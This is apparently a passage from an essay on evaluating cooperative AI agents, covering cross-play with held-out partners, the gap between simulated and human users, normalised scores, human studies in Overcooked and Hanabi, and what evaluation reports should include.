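Plain self-play came last every time, which inflates the correlations. Without it, the correlation for self-play partners drops to −0.80, so a developer who used that test to choose among the other four methods would have picked the one that did worst with people. Five methods in one kitchen are weak evidence, and in another kitchen, Coordination Ring, all the correlations were at least 0.70. But *JaxAHT* offers an explanation for COLE's rise to first place. In that paper's tests too, COLE did best with partners trained by ordinary independent learning, probably because COLE's own training partners resemble them.

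Language models show the same dependence on partners. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, 2026) put each model in a team with a scripted teammate who either behaves well or causes a problem, for instance by urging an unsafe shortcut. They count only tasks that the model can solve alone when it has all the facts, so a failure should reflect teamwork rather than a lack of ability. At default settings the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 96.8 out of 100 with the well-behaved teammate and 76.6 with the difficult one.

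Developers should choose what to measure based on who an agent's partners will be. If the team will stay together, its joint score is enough. Independent developers should test whether their agents are compatible by pairing agents that did not train together, under the same agreements that will hold in use. The paired agents must also differ from each other in the way the real partners will, because in tests by Hayler and colleagues, agreement between programs written by one language model did not carry over to programs written by different models. An agent that will work with people must be tested with people. If its partners may be strangers who do not share its goal, it must also cooperate with willing partners while resisting exploitation by others, according to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023).

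### When the test partners are the wrong ones

One objection is that whoever chooses the partners may choose badly. If success is relative to a population of partners, a developer with a poor model of that population will measure the wrong thing, even if the measurement is precise.

This happens in practice. One widely used test of customer-service agents has a language model play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people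 scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Four models trained specifically to imitate people or users scored from 46.9 to 67.2.

A developer can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) worked with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail part of the same test. Simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved the success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulators also matched real users least well when those users spoke Indian English or African American Vernacular English.

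A developer can also game the choice of test partners by training with them or by generating them with the same method as the training partners. The standard defence is to hold some partners out of training. Villin and colleagues keep the test population hidden during training and do not let the policy change once testing begins. *JaxAHT* also uses a third group of partners, which appear in neither training nor the final test, to choose its tuning settings. It compares up to 140 settings per method and task, which would have been enough to fit the test partners by selection alone if they had been used for tuning.

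Held-out partners may still be too similar to the training partners. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested two methods that are supposed to adapt during play. Both did moderately better with held-out partners trained by reinforcement learning than with hand-written ones, which came from a different family. Neither method improved much during the game with either kind of partner.

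Partners that look different can also call for the same response, so Wang and colleagues select test partners by the responses they require. They first train many candidates, each with the normal reward plus a bonus or penalty for particular events in the kitchen. They then train a best response to each candidate and keep a subset of candidates whose best responses differ as much as possible. These partners reproduced the human ranking in Counter Circuit. However, someone has to write the list of events, and Wang and colleagues concede that it may not capture everyone an agent will meet.

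A second defence is to use several pools of partners. *JaxAHT* combines hand-written programs, agents trained with four learning methods and, in some games, policies based on records of human play. In its comparison, no training method came first on all five tasks. Some older methods were surprisingly competitive once every method had the same amount of training and proper tuning, so part of the progress reported earlier may have come from uneven tuning.

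Pools of mixed ability raise a further difficulty, since a low reward may be the partner's fault. Wang and colleagues proposed dividing by what a best response would earn:

J(π, σ) / J(BR(σ), σ).

A normalised score divides an agent's return by the best return possible with the same partner. An agent that earns 40 where 50 is possible scores 0.8, and one that earns 100 where 200 is possible scores 0.5. But nobody knows the best possible return in a large game. *JaxAHT* estimated it by training an agent with one partner at a time. Agents trained with many partners sometimes beat these estimates, so the paper raised the estimates to the best results seen. An agent's normalised score can therefore fall later if someone finds a better response to the same partner.

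The third defence is to publish the whole matrix, with a separate score for every pairing. Readers who expect a different mixture of partners can then apply their own weights, as with the share w in the lever game. A matrix can't make up for partners that nobody included, but unlike a single average, it shows which partners were included.

### Tests with people

Dizdarević and colleagues, who built humanlike partners for Hanabi from recorded games, say the ultimate test of these partners is direct play with people. Their results also show that predicting people is a different skill from cooperating with them. Of the two-player agents they tested under the challenge's data limits, the one that only imitated human players predicted human moves best but averaged just 2.12 points with the humanlike partners. The agent trained with the fourth level of off-belief learning, which used no human data,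 predicted moves less well but averaged 21.04 points.

Recent studies in Overcooked do recruit people. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) had 40 participants play six rounds, each with a different kind of agent, in random order. The random order matters because people get better at the game with practice. For each round, the program drew the agent from one of five training runs, so the result did not depend on one lucky run.

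*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents in cross-play, in play with a program that imitates people, and in play with 73 participants. Its method, which trains an agent with many partners in many kitchens, came first in all three tests. Their agreement makes the result more convincing than any single test would, though the human test covered only two kitchens and one short game with each agent.

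The same study shows that new environments cause problems as well as new partners. In a simpler task, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. Every method did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. An agent trained by self-play in many layouts coped with new positions but did worse with new partners, and when both were new it earned about half as much as the agent trained for both. In Overcooked, methods trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 unfamiliar ones. A score with new partners in the training kitchen may therefore be a poor guide to performance with new partners elsewhere, so tests need a set of environments as well as a set of partners.

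Studies with people also collect opinions, because a team can score well while the person finds the agent frustrating. Participants in Zhang, Liang and colleagues' study rated the researchers' agent the most adaptable and the least frustrating. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), with 119 participants, reports trust and teamwork fluency alongside the team score. It excludes games with inactive participants, which is sensible for comparing agents, but an agent in use will meet inactive partners too, so the published average reflects more attentive partners than the agent would actually have.

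Scores over several games can show how a team changes, which a first game together can't. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from one round of Overcooked to the next as they worked out a shared strategy. Teams of one person and one AI agent scored about the same each round, but the share of dishes each partner delivered changed. Testing for only one round would therefore underrate the human pairs, and recording only team scores would miss the change in how the mixed teams divided the work.

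### What an evaluation should report

Readers need to know which agents trained together. "Our agents scored 24" could describe agents that trained together, agents from separate runs of one program, or agents with no training in common. If the agents came from separate runs, researchers should state whether the runs shared a seed, a program or a set of training partners.

A report should also list the held-out partners and explain how the researchers obtained them, whether anyone used them to choose settings, and which people or games were excluded. Keeping some test items private helps, as Wu and colleagues do by publishing 160 of their tasks and withholding 80. Gemini 4 Argon leads GPT-6 Astra on the public tasks, 78.7 to 76.9, but trails it on the private ones, 72.7 to 75.8. The margins of error are between 4 and 7 points, so neither lead means much. Reporting only the public scores,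 without margins, would have made Gemini 4 Argon look like the clear winner.

The report should also include what the developers could agree on beforehand, whether that was a learning rule, names for the actions, a published set of conventions, or nothing. A score achieved under one agreement may not carry over to partners who never made it.

Finally, results should include the spread of scores as well as the mean. On the two-player leaderboard that Dizdarević and colleagues maintain, other-play has a mean of 13.91 and a median of 19. An agent would get almost exactly these figures if it scored 19 in 73% of games and zero in the rest, by losing all its lives. A method that trains with a population of partners has a slightly higher mean, 14.01, but a lower median, 16, so which method ranks higher depends on whether they are compared by mean or median.

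A confidence interval does not replace the spread of scores across partners, because it narrows as the agents play more games, while the differences between partners remain. Wang and colleagues average only the middle half of the scores so that outliers affect the result less. Under this measure, an agent tested with 20 partners could fail completely with four of them, match the best response with the other 16, and still get a perfect score. For the lever game, an adequate report could be very short: ten agents from separate runs of other-play, with no shared labels, earned 0.9 with one another and 0 with each of nine held-out self-play agents.
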